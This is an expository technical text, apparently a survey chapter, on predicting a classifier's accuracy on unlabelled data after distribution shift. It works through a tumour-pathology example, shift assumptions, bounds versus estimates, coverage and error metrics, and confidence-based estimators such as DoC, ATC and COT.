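# Predicting a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data after a distribution shift: bounds, their error and their coverage

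## Predicting accuracy without target labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it assigns correctly. One normally measures accuracy on a test set of inputs whose correct classes, or labels, are known. That measurement holds for data like the test set. On other kinds of data, the classifier's accuracy usually changes, and often nobody has labelled the new data. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, gave an early formal statement of the problem: find a function that takes a trained classifier and an unlabelled dataset and returns a number between 0 and 1, as close as possible to the classifier's accuracy on that dataset. Other researchers look for a lower bound, a number that the accuracy should not fall below.

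### One classifier, one new hospital

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shifts, includes one from pathology. The task is to classify whether a 96-by-96-pixel image of lymph node tissue contains tumour. The images are cut from slides of tissue from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. The slides come from five hospitals, which differ in their patients and in their staining and scanning methods. A standard neural network classified 93.2% of new images correctly when they came from the hospitals in its training data, and 70.3% when they came from another hospital. The benchmark balances the two classes, so random guessing would score 50%, and the network lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

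Part of that drop may come from the new hospital's slides being harder to read rather than from the move itself. The cause doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how well the classifier will do there. Earlier results are also a weak guide, because accuracy at the new hospital varied with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across the benchmark's repeated training runs.

They could report 70.3% only because they had the new hospital's labels. Someone about to install the classifier has only the classifier, labelled patches from the old hospitals that were not used in training, and unlabelled patches from the new one. They want to know the classifier's accuracy at the new hospital, but labelling patches there would take a pathologist's time. In other fields, labels arrive late. A bank may learn that a loan was bad only months after granting it, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and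 colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*.

When labels can be obtained, a modest number is enough to estimate accuracy. According to *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026), estimating it to within α with probability at least 1 − δ requires a number of fresh labelled samples proportional to ln(1/δ)/α². With the constants from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random samples, labelling 738 randomly chosen patches gives the accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% probability. What follows assumes that even these few hundred labels are unavailable.

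Some notation will help. Write $S$ for the source distribution, which produced the labelled data, and $T$ for the target distribution, on which the classifier will run. One pair of source and target is a shift. An input is $x$, its label $y$, and the class that the classifier predicts is $h(x)$. The 0-1 error charges 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, however near the miss, and its average over the target is

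$$\epsilon_T(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim T}\left[h(x) \neq y\right].$$

Target accuracy is $1-\epsilon_T(h)$. The source error $\epsilon_S(h)$ has the same form, and the labelled patches from the old hospitals suffice to measure it.

### Logits, confidence and calibration

Most methods use more of a network's output than the predicted class. A network transforms its input through many layers. The numbers that enter the last layer are the features, a compressed description of the input, and the last layer turns them into one raw score per class, the logits. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. A function called softmax converts the logits $z_1,\dots,z_k$ into positive numbers that sum to one,

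$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}},$$

and the largest of these is the network's confidence. If a patch receives a logit of 2 for tumour and 0 for normal, the network predicts tumour with confidence 0.88.

This arithmetic does not guarantee that 0.88 is the true probability of being right. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it correctly classifies 80% of the patches to which it assigns confidence 0.8. Modern networks tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared two networks on the same set of everyday images. The average confidence of a small, older network was close to its accuracy, while the average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy.

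The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes choosing the temperature that makes held-out labels most likely under the model. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that networks are commonly overconfident, so the fitted temperature usually exceeds 1 and softens the probabilities. For example, a temperature of 2 turns the logits 2 and 0 into 1 and 0, which lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73. Scaling preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

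If a network is calibrated on the target data, its average confidence there equals its accuracy, and computing that average takes no labels. But temperature scaling needs labels, and only source labels are available. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, observe that networks calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on data from other distributions, and Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, report the same difficulty for many calibration methods. Checking calibration on the target would also require the missing target labels.

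### What can change between source and target

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the labelling rule does not ($p_T(x) \neq p_S(x)$, but $p_T(y\mid x) = p_S(y\mid x)$). For example, the new hospital may send more patches of fatty tissue, while any given patch is as likely to be tumour as before. Under label shift, the class proportions change but the appearance of each class does not ($p_T(y) \neq p_S(y)$, but $p_T(x\mid y) = p_S(x\mid y)$). A hospital that sees more advanced disease would have more tumour patches, each looking like tumour patches elsewhere. The labelling rule $p(y\mid x)$ may itself change, for instance if the new hospital's pathologists count small clusters of tumour cells that the old ones ignored. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this concept shift, but only when the mix of inputs stays the same.

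If one knows that a shift is of the covariate or the label type, the target accuracy follows from the data in hand. The method is to reweight the labelled source examples until they resemble the target. Under covariate shift,

$$\epsilon_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise; under label shift the weight is $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$ instead.

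A toy version of the hospital example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose patches are either dark or pale, and the classifier calls every dark patch a tumour. At the old hospitals, half the patches contain tumour. Of the tumour patches, 80% are dark, as are 5% of the normal ones. Source accuracy is 87.5%, and 42.5% of all patches are dark. At the new hospital, only 12.5% of patches are dark, and none are labelled.

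Under covariate shift, a dark patch is still tumour with probability 0.40/0.425, or 94.1%, and a pale patch is still normal with probability 82.6%. The target accuracy is therefore 0.125 × 0.941 + 0.875 × 0.826, or 84.0%.

Under label shift, tumour patches are still dark 80% of the time and normal ones 5%, so the share $\pi$ of tumour patches must satisfy $0.80\pi + 0.05(1-\pi) = 0.125$, which gives $\pi = 0.10$. The target accuracy is then 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95, or 93.5%. This is a rise of 6 points, whereas the other assumption gives a fall of 3.5 points from the same data.

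Garg and colleagues make this argument with two overlapping bell curves instead of dark and pale patches, and conclude that no method can be right under both assumptions. The two answers can coincide, although they claim that the answers differ for every classifier. If the toy classifier had been right on 90% of each class, both calculations would have given 90%. This doesn't help in practice, because nobody can tell without target labels whether the answers coincide for this reason.

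Leest and colleagues show the same thing on real data, using a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. They simulated a real fall in listening and, separately, a database fault that wrote zeros into the activity records of half the users. Both lower the activity figures the model receives. They estimated the model's F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that balances false alarms against missed cases, with two methods. Importance weighting is the covariate-shift formula above. Optimal transport pairs current records with labelled older ones and keeps the old labels, which is correct if only the recording has changed. The table gives the average absolute difference between estimated and actual F1 over 30 random draws.

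| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening fell | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records went wrong | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator did well where its assumption held. Elsewhere it did worse than simply supposing that nothing had happened.

The reweighting formula for covariate shift also requires every kind of input found in the target to occur in the source. If the new hospital uses a stain that the old ones never used, $p_S(x)$ is zero for its patches and the weight is undefined. It is then hard to say what an unchanged labelling rule would mean for those patches. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that the usual pointwise definitions of a change in labelling fail where source and target inputs do not overlap, because there is no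 source label distribution to compare with the target one.

### Estimates and bounds

Suppose that the classifier's true accuracy at the new hospital is 70%. One method predicts an accuracy of about 76%, and another predicts at least 58%. The 76% is an estimate, which is meant to be close to the true accuracy but can fall on either side of it. Here it is 6 points too high. The 58% is a lower bound, which is meant not to exceed the true accuracy. It is valid because it is below 70%, even though it is 12 points away.

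Whether the estimate or the bound is more useful depends on the decision. If the hospital requires 72% accuracy, relying on the estimate means accepting a classifier that falls short, while relying on the bound means rejecting it. If the hospital requires 65%, the estimate leads to the right decision, but the bound leads the hospital to reject a classifier that is good enough. Estimates suit decisions where errors in either direction do about equal harm, such as choosing which of ten hospitals should get the next batch of labels. Bounds are better when installing a bad classifier does far more harm than delaying a good one. Estimates should therefore be scored by their average distance from the true accuracy (mean absolute error), and bounds by the fraction that are valid (coverage) and how far below the true accuracy they lie. Coverage alone is not enough, because a bound of "at least 0%"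 is always valid but vacuous, meaning that it excludes nothing.

Bounds often come with a small probability δ of failure, say 1%. This δ covers only the risk of an unlucky sample. The assumption behind the bound may also be false, and a larger sample does not reduce that risk.

Theoretical papers generally state upper bounds on error. All results below appear as accuracies, so "error at most 42%" becomes "accuracy at least 58%".

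### Why every method needs an assumption

In the tumour example, the new hospital might use a stain that makes its patches unlike any source patch. Two worlds, A and B, could then have the same source patches, source labels and target images but different target labels. In world A, the classifier labels 90% of the target patches correctly. In world B, every target patch has the opposite label from the one it has in world A, so the classifier's accuracy is 10%.

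A method for predicting accuracy works from the classifier, the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data. All three are identical in the two worlds, so the method returns the same number $a$ in both. (If it involves chance, it draws $a$ from the same distribution.) But

$$|a - 0.9| + |a - 0.1| \geq 0.8,$$

so in at least one world the prediction misses by 40 points or more. A bound that is valid in both worlds cannot exceed 10%. Add a world C, where every target label contradicts the classifier, and the only bound valid in all of them is "at least 0%".

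Collecting more unlabelled patches does not help, because the worlds differ only in their labels. Assuming that a single fixed rule labels every patch at every hospital does not help either. No target patch resembles a source patch, so one rule can fit all the source labels and still give the labels of world A, B or C on the target.

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, even with complete knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy if and only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one labelling rule $p_T(y\mid x)$. The proof takes two rules that both fit the data and constructs a classifier that agrees with the second wherever they differ, so its error is strictly larger under the first. Garg and colleagues conclude that finding the accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier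 for the target. This applies to methods meant to work on every classifier. A method for one given classifier needs only the rate at which the true labelling rule agrees with it. Many different rules may give the same rate, so such a method might predict accuracy without first solving the target task.

World B can reasonably be ruled out, because a classifier that is right on 93% of patches at one hospital does not get nearly all patches wrong at the next. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) makes the same argument, noting that true labels are not chosen to defeat a particular classifier and that test accuracies would be exactly 0% if they were. Ruling out world B is still an assumption about which labelling rules are plausible, and the proof shows only that some such assumption is necessary.

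A method's usefulness therefore depends partly on what it assumes and whether anyone can judge that assumption in a new case. Rosenfeld and Garg note that earlier estimators rely on experimental evidence. Those estimators were accurate on the shifts that researchers tried, so whatever condition makes them work presumably held there. Anyone who uses one at a new hospital assumes that the same unstated condition holds again. Rosenfeld and Garg's own method, Dis², also needs an assumption, but they state it explicitly. They assume, roughly, that some simple alternative labelling of the data would make the classifier look at least as bad on the target as it really is. A user can compare this assumption with what they know of the new hospital and foresee some of the cases in which it is likely to fail.

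## Scoring a method by error, coverage and overestimation

Researchers test a prediction method on shifts for which they have target labels. They hide the labels from the method, then compare the accuracy it predicts with the accuracy calculated from the labels. Rosenfeld and Garg summarise the results over many shifts with three scores: mean absolute error, coverage and overestimation. Mishra and Liu (2025) use the same three scores in *ODD*, their modification of Dis².

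### One prediction per shift

"Accuracy is at least 58%" is a claim about a distribution, so checking it takes a labelled sample from the new hospital. A single patch shows only whether the classifier is right or wrong on that patch. The whole sample yields one comparison between predicted and true accuracy, so a method that overestimates the accuracy at a hospital that supplied 100,000 patches has failed once. Another 100,000 patches from the same hospital would add almost no evidence about how likely the method is to fail at the next one.

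Each prediction is for one classifier under one shift. Rosenfeld and Garg used 11 image datasets and five ways of training a classifier, and counted each combination of target and training method separately.

The "true" accuracy in such a comparison is itself measured on a test set, which for some of their targets has as few as 68 images. If a classifier's accuracy on the target distribution is 70%, its measured accuracy on 68 images has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. A method that returned exactly 70% would differ from the measured accuracy by about 4.4 points on average and would count as invalid about half the time. With 500 images the standard error falls to 2 points, but a little over a fifth of the shifts in one of their analyses had fewer than 500.

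### The three scores

Let $a_i$ be the true accuracy and $\hat a_i$ the predicted accuracy in the $i$-th of $n$ predictions. The mean absolute error and the coverage $c$ are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat a_i - a_i\right|, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\hat a_i \leq a_i\},$$

and the overestimation $O$ is the average error of the invalid predictions alone:

$$O = \frac{\sum_{i:\,\hat a_i > a_i}(\hat a_i - a_i)}{\#\{i : \hat a_i > a_i\}}.$$

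Overestimation measures how bad a method's failures are, on average. If every prediction is valid, there are no failures to average, and both papers report it as zero.

Here is an invented example with five shifts and two methods. All figures are percentages, and errors are predicted minus true accuracy.

| True accuracy | A predicts | Error of A | B predicts | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 91 | +1 | 80 | −10 |
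| 80 | 82 | +2 | 68 | −12 |
| 70 | 75 | +5 | 55 | −15 |
| 60 | 69 | +9 | 45 | −15 |
| 50 | 63 | +13 | 33 | −17 |

Method A has an MAE of 6 points and a coverage of 0 out of 5, while method B has an MAE of 13.8 points and a coverage of 5 out of 5. By MAE alone, A is more than twice as good.

Suppose these are five hospitals, and each will install the classifier if its predicted accuracy there is at least 65%. If they rely on A, four install it, including the one where its true accuracy is only 60%. If they rely on B, two install it, and the hospital where its true accuracy is 70% does not. Each method leads to one wrong decision, but A's error puts into use a classifier that falls short of the 65% threshold.

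### How the scores fit together

The three scores are linked. Write $U$ for the average shortfall of the valid predictions, meaning how far below the true accuracy they lie. Of the $n$ predictions, $cn$ are valid and their absolute errors add up to $cnU$. The other $(1-c)n$ are invalid and theirs add up to $(1-c)nO$. Dividing the total by $n$ gives

$$\text{MAE} = c\,U + (1-c)\,O.$$

If one keeps the signs, so that shortfalls count as negative, the same split gives the mean signed error $b$:

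$$b = (1-c)\,O - c\,U = 2(1-c)\,O - \text{MAE}.$$

(When one of the two groups is empty, its term is zero.) Papers in this field usually don't report $b$, but the last expression gives it in terms of the scores they do report. For example, one estimator in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests had an MAE of 6.7 points, a coverage of 30% and an overestimation of 8.4 points. Overestimates contributed 0.7 × 8.4 = 5.9 points of the MAE and underestimates contributed the other 0.8, so its predictions were 5.1 points too high on average.

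People often call such estimators "accurate on average", which can mean either that the errors are small or that they cancel out. Method A's errors are small but don't cancel. Its mean signed error is +6 points, equal to its MAE, because all its errors are overestimates. Suppose a method C predicts 84, 86, 64, 66 and 44 for the same five shifts. Every prediction is 6 points off, so C has the same MAE as A, but three predictions are too low and two are too high, which gives a mean signed error of −1.2.

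The average error also doesn't show how much the error varies between the rows of the table. A's average error is 6 points, but it is 1 point off at one hospital and 13 points off at another. Someone applying A to a single new hospital can't tell which of these errors to expect. In this example the error is largest where the classifier does worst, and Rosenfeld and Garg found the same pattern in real estimators.

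### Good scores from poor methods

A method can do well on any one of these scores without being useful. For example, a lower bound of 0% on accuracy always holds, so it has perfect coverage but is uninformative. The same problem exists in conformal prediction, which attaches a set of possible labels to each input. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that an infinite threshold is always valid because it lets every label into the set, so validity alone requires no target labels.

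A method that ignores the data can also have a good MAE. In the example, predicting 70% for every hospital gives an MAE of 12 points, which is lower than B's, although choosing a good constant requires some idea of how accuracies are usually spread. Gneiting (2009) gives a similar case in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, using a simulated volatile asset price. A forecaster who knew the underlying process and predicted the true expected value each day had a mean absolute error of 0.97, while a pessimist who predicted 0.05 every day had an error of 0.96.

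The median, not the mean, minimises the expected absolute error. The simulated prices were usually low but occasionally very high, which put the mean well above the median. A forecaster who reported the median instead of the mean scored 0.86.

A method designed only to minimise MAE, and whose uncertainty is well calibrated, reports the median of the plausible accuracies. It is therefore valid about half the time and shouldn't be expected to reach 99% coverage. But coverage of 10% or 30% over many shifts is too low to be explained by minimising MAE alone, and means that the estimates tend to be too high.

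Overestimation is the least reliable of the three measures because it may be calculated from very few predictions. In Rosenfeld and Garg's main comparison, the form of Dis² that they recommend had a coverage of 0.9889 and an overestimation of 0.11 percentage points. When Mishra and Liu reran the method, its coverage was 0.9890 and its overestimation was 1.71 points. The first coverage corresponds to 89 valid predictions out of 90, and the second to 90 out of 91. Each overestimation figure is therefore the error on a single shift, so the fifteenfold difference between them is no evidence that the method got worse.

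Overestimation can even improve as a method becomes less reliable. Suppose a method is valid on four shifts and 10 points too high on a fifth, so its overestimation is 10 points. Raising the four valid predictions until each is 1 point too high reduces the overestimation to 2.8 points, while coverage drops from 80% to zero. The product $(1-c)\,O$, which averages the overestimates over all the shifts, does not have this defect and rises from 2 to 2.8 points.

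Gneiting's remedy is to match the score to the quantity requested. If that is a figure that the accuracy will fall below with probability $\alpha$, a suitable score gives a penalty of $1-\alpha$ for each point of overestimation and $\alpha$ for each point of underestimation. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the penalty per point is 19 times as large for overestimation. The average penalty is $(1-\alpha)(1-c)\,O + \alpha\,c\,U$, so anyone can compute it from the usual three scores. The values for the invented example are as follows, and lower is better.

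| Predictor | MAE | Coverage | Overestimation | Average charge, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 6.0 | 0% | 6.0 | 5.70 |
| Method B | 13.8 | 100% | none | 0.69 |
| Always 0% | 70.0 | 100% | none | 3.50 |
| Always 50% | 20.0 | 100% | none | 1.00 |
| Always 70% | 12.0 | 60% | 15.0 | 6.00 |

B now ranks first, ahead of the predictors that ignore the data. The exact ratio of 19 to 1 is not critical here, because B's average penalty is lower than A's whenever a point of overestimation does more than 2.3 times the harm of a point of underestimation (2.3 is the ratio of their MAEs). A hospital can therefore choose between A and B if it can say roughly how much worse it is to install a bad classifier than to reject a good one.

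### How uncertain a measured coverage is

A measured coverage of 89 out of 90 leaves some uncertainty about the true coverage, because 90 predictions is not a large sample. The textbook interval for a proportion is the measured value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from 96.7% to 101.1%, although coverage cannot exceed 100%. For 90 valid predictions out of 90, the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value 100%.

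Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) describe both faults in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Their paper is about language models' test scores, but the same arithmetic applies to any proportion. In their simulations with 100 test questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%, or a simple Bayesian one. The Clopper-Pearson interval, computed from exact binomial probabilities, is somewhat wider than necessary, so it tends to contain the true value more often than its stated rate.

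If a method's bound holds on 89 of 90 shifts, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its coverage is about 94% to 99.97%, and the Wilson interval is 94% to 99.8%. The data are therefore consistent with failure rates from about one shift in 3,000 to one in 17. Even if the bound held on all 90 shifts, the lower end of the interval would be only 96%.

All these intervals assume that the predictions are independent, but they aren't. In Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, all targets from one dataset share a source distribution, and all classifiers for that dataset share a network architecture. Four of the 11 datasets consist of ImageNet images. If a method's assumption fails for one classifier on one target, it may well fail for a similar classifier on the same target.

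*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the standard adjustment for grouped data as a sliding scale, from counting every item in full when items within a group are unrelated to counting the whole group as one observation when they always agree. The paper's example is exam questions about a shared text, but the same reasoning applies to predictions on a shared dataset. If all predictions on a dataset were valid or invalid together, the 90 predictions would count as only 11 observations, one per dataset. A perfect record would then be 11 out of 11, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 72% to 100%. Predictions on one dataset don't always agree, so the correct lower limit is somewhere between 72% and the 96% that applies if all 90 are unrelated.

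The usual formula for adjusting a standard error for grouped results can't measure how strongly failures cluster when there is only one failure. The formula adds to the squared standard error a term for how much results in the same group deviate from the average together. For ten groups of nine predictions with one failure in total, the adjusted standard error is 1.05 percentage points, slightly less than the unadjusted 1.10. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that, with few data, intervals based on this adjustment also contain the true value less often than they should.

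These intervals also don't account for how researchers chose the benchmark shifts, which was by using available data or following earlier papers. The shift to a new hospital is not a random draw from those benchmarks, so 99% coverage on photographs, drawings and satellite images may be a poor guide to coverage on tissue slides.

### Coverage, δ and conformal prediction

Coverage over shifts is the share of predictions that are valid when the hospital changes. It differs from δ, the permitted probability that a bound fails through an unlucky sample. δ applies to a fixed new hospital where the bound's assumption holds. With δ = 1%, if we repeatedly drew fresh samples of patches from the old hospitals and the new one, at most 1% of the recomputed bounds would exceed the true accuracy.

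The theory connects δ to coverage only when the assumption holds. If it holds for 80% of shifts and δ is 1%, the theory guarantees an expected coverage of at least 0.80 × 0.99, or 79.2%. Lowering δ to 0.1% raises this minimum to 79.9%. The theory guarantees nothing for the other 20% of shifts, although some of those bounds may still be valid because they are loose.

A measured coverage of at least 1 − δ therefore doesn't show that the assumption holds everywhere, as Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge. They call their bound "empirically valid all of the time". By this they mean that the share of invalid bounds never exceeded δ in their tests without domain-adversarial training, not that every bound was valid. Measuring coverage also makes it hard to get evidence against the assumption. If each of 90 independent bounds failed with probability exactly 1%, at least one would fail 60% of the time,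 so a single failure is unremarkable. At least four would have to fail before one could conclude, at the usual 5% significance level, that the failure rate is above 1%.

Conformal prediction uses the word "coverage" for something else again. Correia and Louizos (2025) set out the common version in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. One computes, for each labelled example in a calibration set, a score that is high when the label fits the input badly, and takes a threshold that a share 1 − α of these scores do not exceed. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. The guarantee is

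$$\Pr\left(Y \in \mathcal{C}(X)\right) \geq 1-\alpha,$$

where $X$ is one new input, $Y$ its true label and $\mathcal{C}(X)$ the prediction set.

In the tumour example, the set for a patch might contain "tumour", "normal" or both. A coverage of 95% means that the set contains the right label for 95% of patches. The classifier's accuracy may still be 70%, with both labels in the set for many of the difficult patches. So a 95% conformal guarantee doesn't mean that accuracy is at least 95%, or that an accuracy bound will be valid at 95% of hospitals. The guarantee also requires the new patches to come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and Correia and Louizos note that coverage can fall below the guaranteed rate when they don't.

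Some methods aim to give an interval for the accuracy. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) train a system on the known accuracies of many classifiers so that it can predict the accuracy of a new one on unlabelled data. They score it by MAE, but they also aim for an interval around each prediction that contains the true accuracy with probability at least 1 − α. (In their notation, δ is half the width of that interval, not a probability of failure.) Before relying on such an interval, a hospital needs to know whether the probability refers to new samples from one shift or to new shifts. It also needs to know how often the interval lies wholly above the true accuracy, because a 95% interval can miss 5% of the time, and those misses could all be overestimates.

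## Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence, and why the estimates run high

A network is usually less confident on data unlike its training data, and measuring this drop requires no labels for the new data. Several methods use the drop to estimate accuracy. They need only the network's outputs on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Their estimates are often within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on mild shifts, but are usually too high on severe ones.

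An invented example illustrates the first three methods. A network sorts photographs into 20 kinds of animal. On held-out source photographs, its accuracy and average confidence are both 80%. On a new collection, its average confidence is 72% and its true accuracy, which the user doesn't know, is 55%.

### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The simplest estimate is the network's average confidence on the target data. For unlabelled target inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, with $p_j(x)$ the softmax probability of class $j$,

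$$\hat a_{\text{AC}} = C_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j p_j(x_i).$$

In the example the estimate is 72%, which is 17 points too high. Average confidence equals the target accuracy if the network is calibrated on the target, but it can also do so without calibration, because overconfidence on some photographs can offset underconfidence on others. The error of the estimate is $C_T - a_T$, where $a_T$ is the true target accuracy. This is the network's calibration gap on the target, which nobody can compute without target labels.

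The difference of confidences, or DoC, removes the part of this gap that already exists on the source data. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, start from the measured source accuracy $a_S$ and subtract the drop in average confidence from source to target:

$$\hat a_{\text{DoC}} = a_S - (C_S - C_T).$$

Suppose another network also has a source accuracy of 80%, but its average confidence is 90% on the source and 82% on the target. Average confidence predicts a target accuracy of 82%. DoC subtracts the 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy on the source, and so predicts 72%. The network in the earlier example has no such gap, so DoC also predicts 72% for it.

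The error of DoC is $(C_T - a_T) - (C_S - a_S)$, the change in the calibration gap. DoC is therefore right if the network is overconfident by the same amount on both distributions, which means that accuracy and confidence must fall by the same number of points. In the example, confidence fell by 8 points and accuracy by 25. (Guillory and colleagues call this formula DoC-Feat and use "DoC" for a version with a fitted regression, described below. Later papers use "DoC" for the formula above.)

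Temperature scaling on source data also reduces the part of the error that exists before the shift. When Garg and colleagues tested average confidence on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, scaling lowered its mean absolute error from 24.6 points to 8.5.

### Counting the points below a threshold

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, replaces the average with a count. Garg and colleagues first give each input a score $s(x)$ that is high when the network is confident. The score is either the confidence itself or the negative entropy, $\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which takes all the class probabilities into account and is highest when one class has nearly all of the probability. They then choose a threshold $t$ on the source data so that the share of inputs scoring below it equals the source error:

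$$\Pr_{x\sim S}\left[s(x) < t\right] = \epsilon_S(h).$$

The predicted target accuracy is the share of target inputs that reach this threshold,

$$\hat a_{\text{ATC}} = \Pr_{x\sim T}\left[s(x) \geq t\right].$$

In the example, the source error is 20%, so the threshold is the score that 20% of source photographs fall below. On the new collection, 32% fall below it, so ATC predicts an accuracy of 68%, which is 13 points too high.

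ATC does not require every photograph below the threshold to be misclassified. On the source, 9% of all photographs might be mistakes above the threshold and another 9% correct classifications below it. These cancel, and the count comes out right. On the target, the error of ATC is

$$\hat a_{\text{ATC}} - a_T = \Pr_T\left[s \geq t,\ \text{wrong}\right] - \Pr_T\left[s < t,\ \text{right}\right],$$

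so the two groups must still cancel there. In the example they might be 25% and 12%, which gives the 13-point error. The relation between score and correctness has to carry over from source to target, at least well enough to keep the two groups equal.

Garg and colleagues analyse a toy model in which this works exactly for one kind of shift and fails for another. Each input has two cues. One always points to the correct class, though with varying strength, and the other is sometimes misleading. The classifier adds the cues into a single number, whose sign determines the predicted class and whose distance from zero determines the confidence.

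In an invented example, the sum is positive when it favours the correct class. On tissue patches where the second cue misleads, the sums are spread evenly from −2 to 8, so the classifier gets 20% of these patches wrong. On all other patches the sums run from 4 to 14, so the classifier is always right. If the cue misleads on 10% of source patches, the source error is 2%. The ATC threshold is then a distance of 1 from zero, because 20% of the misleading patches and none of the others have sums between −1 and 1.

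Suppose that at a new hospital the second cue misleads on half the patches. The error rises to 10%, and 10% of patches lie within a distance of 1 from zero, so ATC's estimate is exactly right. Now suppose that the reliable cue is also fainter at the new hospital, so that the sums for misleading patches run only from −2 to 0.5. The classifier gets 80% of these patches wrong, but only 60% of them lie within a distance of 1 from zero. The true accuracy is 60%, but ATC predicts 70% because it counts the mistakes between −2 and −1 as correct.

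### Matching predictions to the source labels

Confidence optimal transport, or COT, adds the assumption that the target contains the classes in about the same proportions as the source. In *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) measure how closely the network's outputs can be matched to labels in those proportions.

Represent a label $y$ as a vector $e_y$ with a 1 for its class and 0 for every other class. COT pairs each target input's probability vector with one label vector, using each class as often as its source share allows. The cost of a pair is the largest difference between the two vectors in any one position, and COT chooses the pairing with the lowest average cost. That average is the predicted error:

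$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{COT}} = W_\infty\left(P_T(p),\ P_S(e_y)\right),$$

where $P_T(p)$ is the distribution of probability vectors on the target, $P_S(e_y)$ is the distribution of labels on the source, and $W_\infty$, a Wasserstein distance, is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other.

The largest entrywise difference between a probability vector $p$ and a label vector $e_y$ is $1 - p_y$. COT's predicted accuracy is therefore the highest average probability that the outputs can give to their assigned labels, over all ways of assigning labels in the source proportions.

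For instance, suppose half the source patches contain tumour. On 100 patches from a new hospital, the network predicts tumour for 80 and normal for 20, each with confidence 0.9. Average confidence is 90%. COT keeps the source proportions, so it can assign the label "tumour" to only 50 patches. The other 30 patches predicted as tumour must take the label "normal", to which the network gave a probability of 0.1. COT's predicted accuracy is therefore (70 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.1)/100, or 66%.

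If half of the new hospital's patches really are tumour, at least 30 of the 100 predictions are wrong, however confident the model is. Lu and colleagues call this distance between the predicted and true class proportions the pseudo-label shift. It is a lower bound on the true error, but computing it requires the true proportions, so COT uses the source proportions instead.

COT would predict the average confidence if it could use the labels in any proportions, because each input would then take its most probable label. COT therefore never predicts a higher accuracy than average confidence does, so in the animal example it cannot exceed 72%. Lu and colleagues prove that, if the class proportions carry over, COT's predicted error is at least half the pseudo-label shift. This is because, by the triangle inequality, the pseudo-label shift is at most the sum of the errors predicted by average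 confidence and by COT, and COT's is at least as large as the other.

Even with this guarantee, COT is not a bound on accuracy. If the network calls 25 tumour patches normal and 25 normal patches tumour, still with confidence 0.9, the predicted class proportions are exactly right. COT then has nothing to correct and predicts 90% accuracy, while the true accuracy is 50%. COT is right only if the class proportions stay the same after the shift and the average probability of the matched labels equals the accuracy.

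Lu and colleagues also give a thresholded version, COTT, which counts the pairs whose cost reaches a threshold. They choose the threshold as in ATC, so that the count equals the error on source data.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

Other methods compare the predictions of several networks. The version that Garg and colleagues tested trains two networks on the same data with different random choices and takes the rate at which they disagree on the target data as the predicted error. This misses every input on which both networks make the same mistake, and such mistakes are common when the networks share their training data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead uses many networks. It reports that when their source and target accuracies lie along a line, the rates at which pairs of them agree usually lie along a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement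 requires no labels, so one can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to convert a network's source accuracy into a predicted target accuracy. Users can check without labels whether the agreement rates lie on a line, but not whether the accuracies lie on the same one.

### Why the estimates run high

The estimates run high because confidence usually falls more slowly than accuracy. Softmax only compares the classes and does not measure whether an input resembles the training data. Lu and colleagues mention a network that has learned the class "dog" from golden retrievers and is then shown huskies. A husky may share few features with any training photograph, but if those features favour "wolf" over the other classes, the network can still classify it as a wolf with high confidence.

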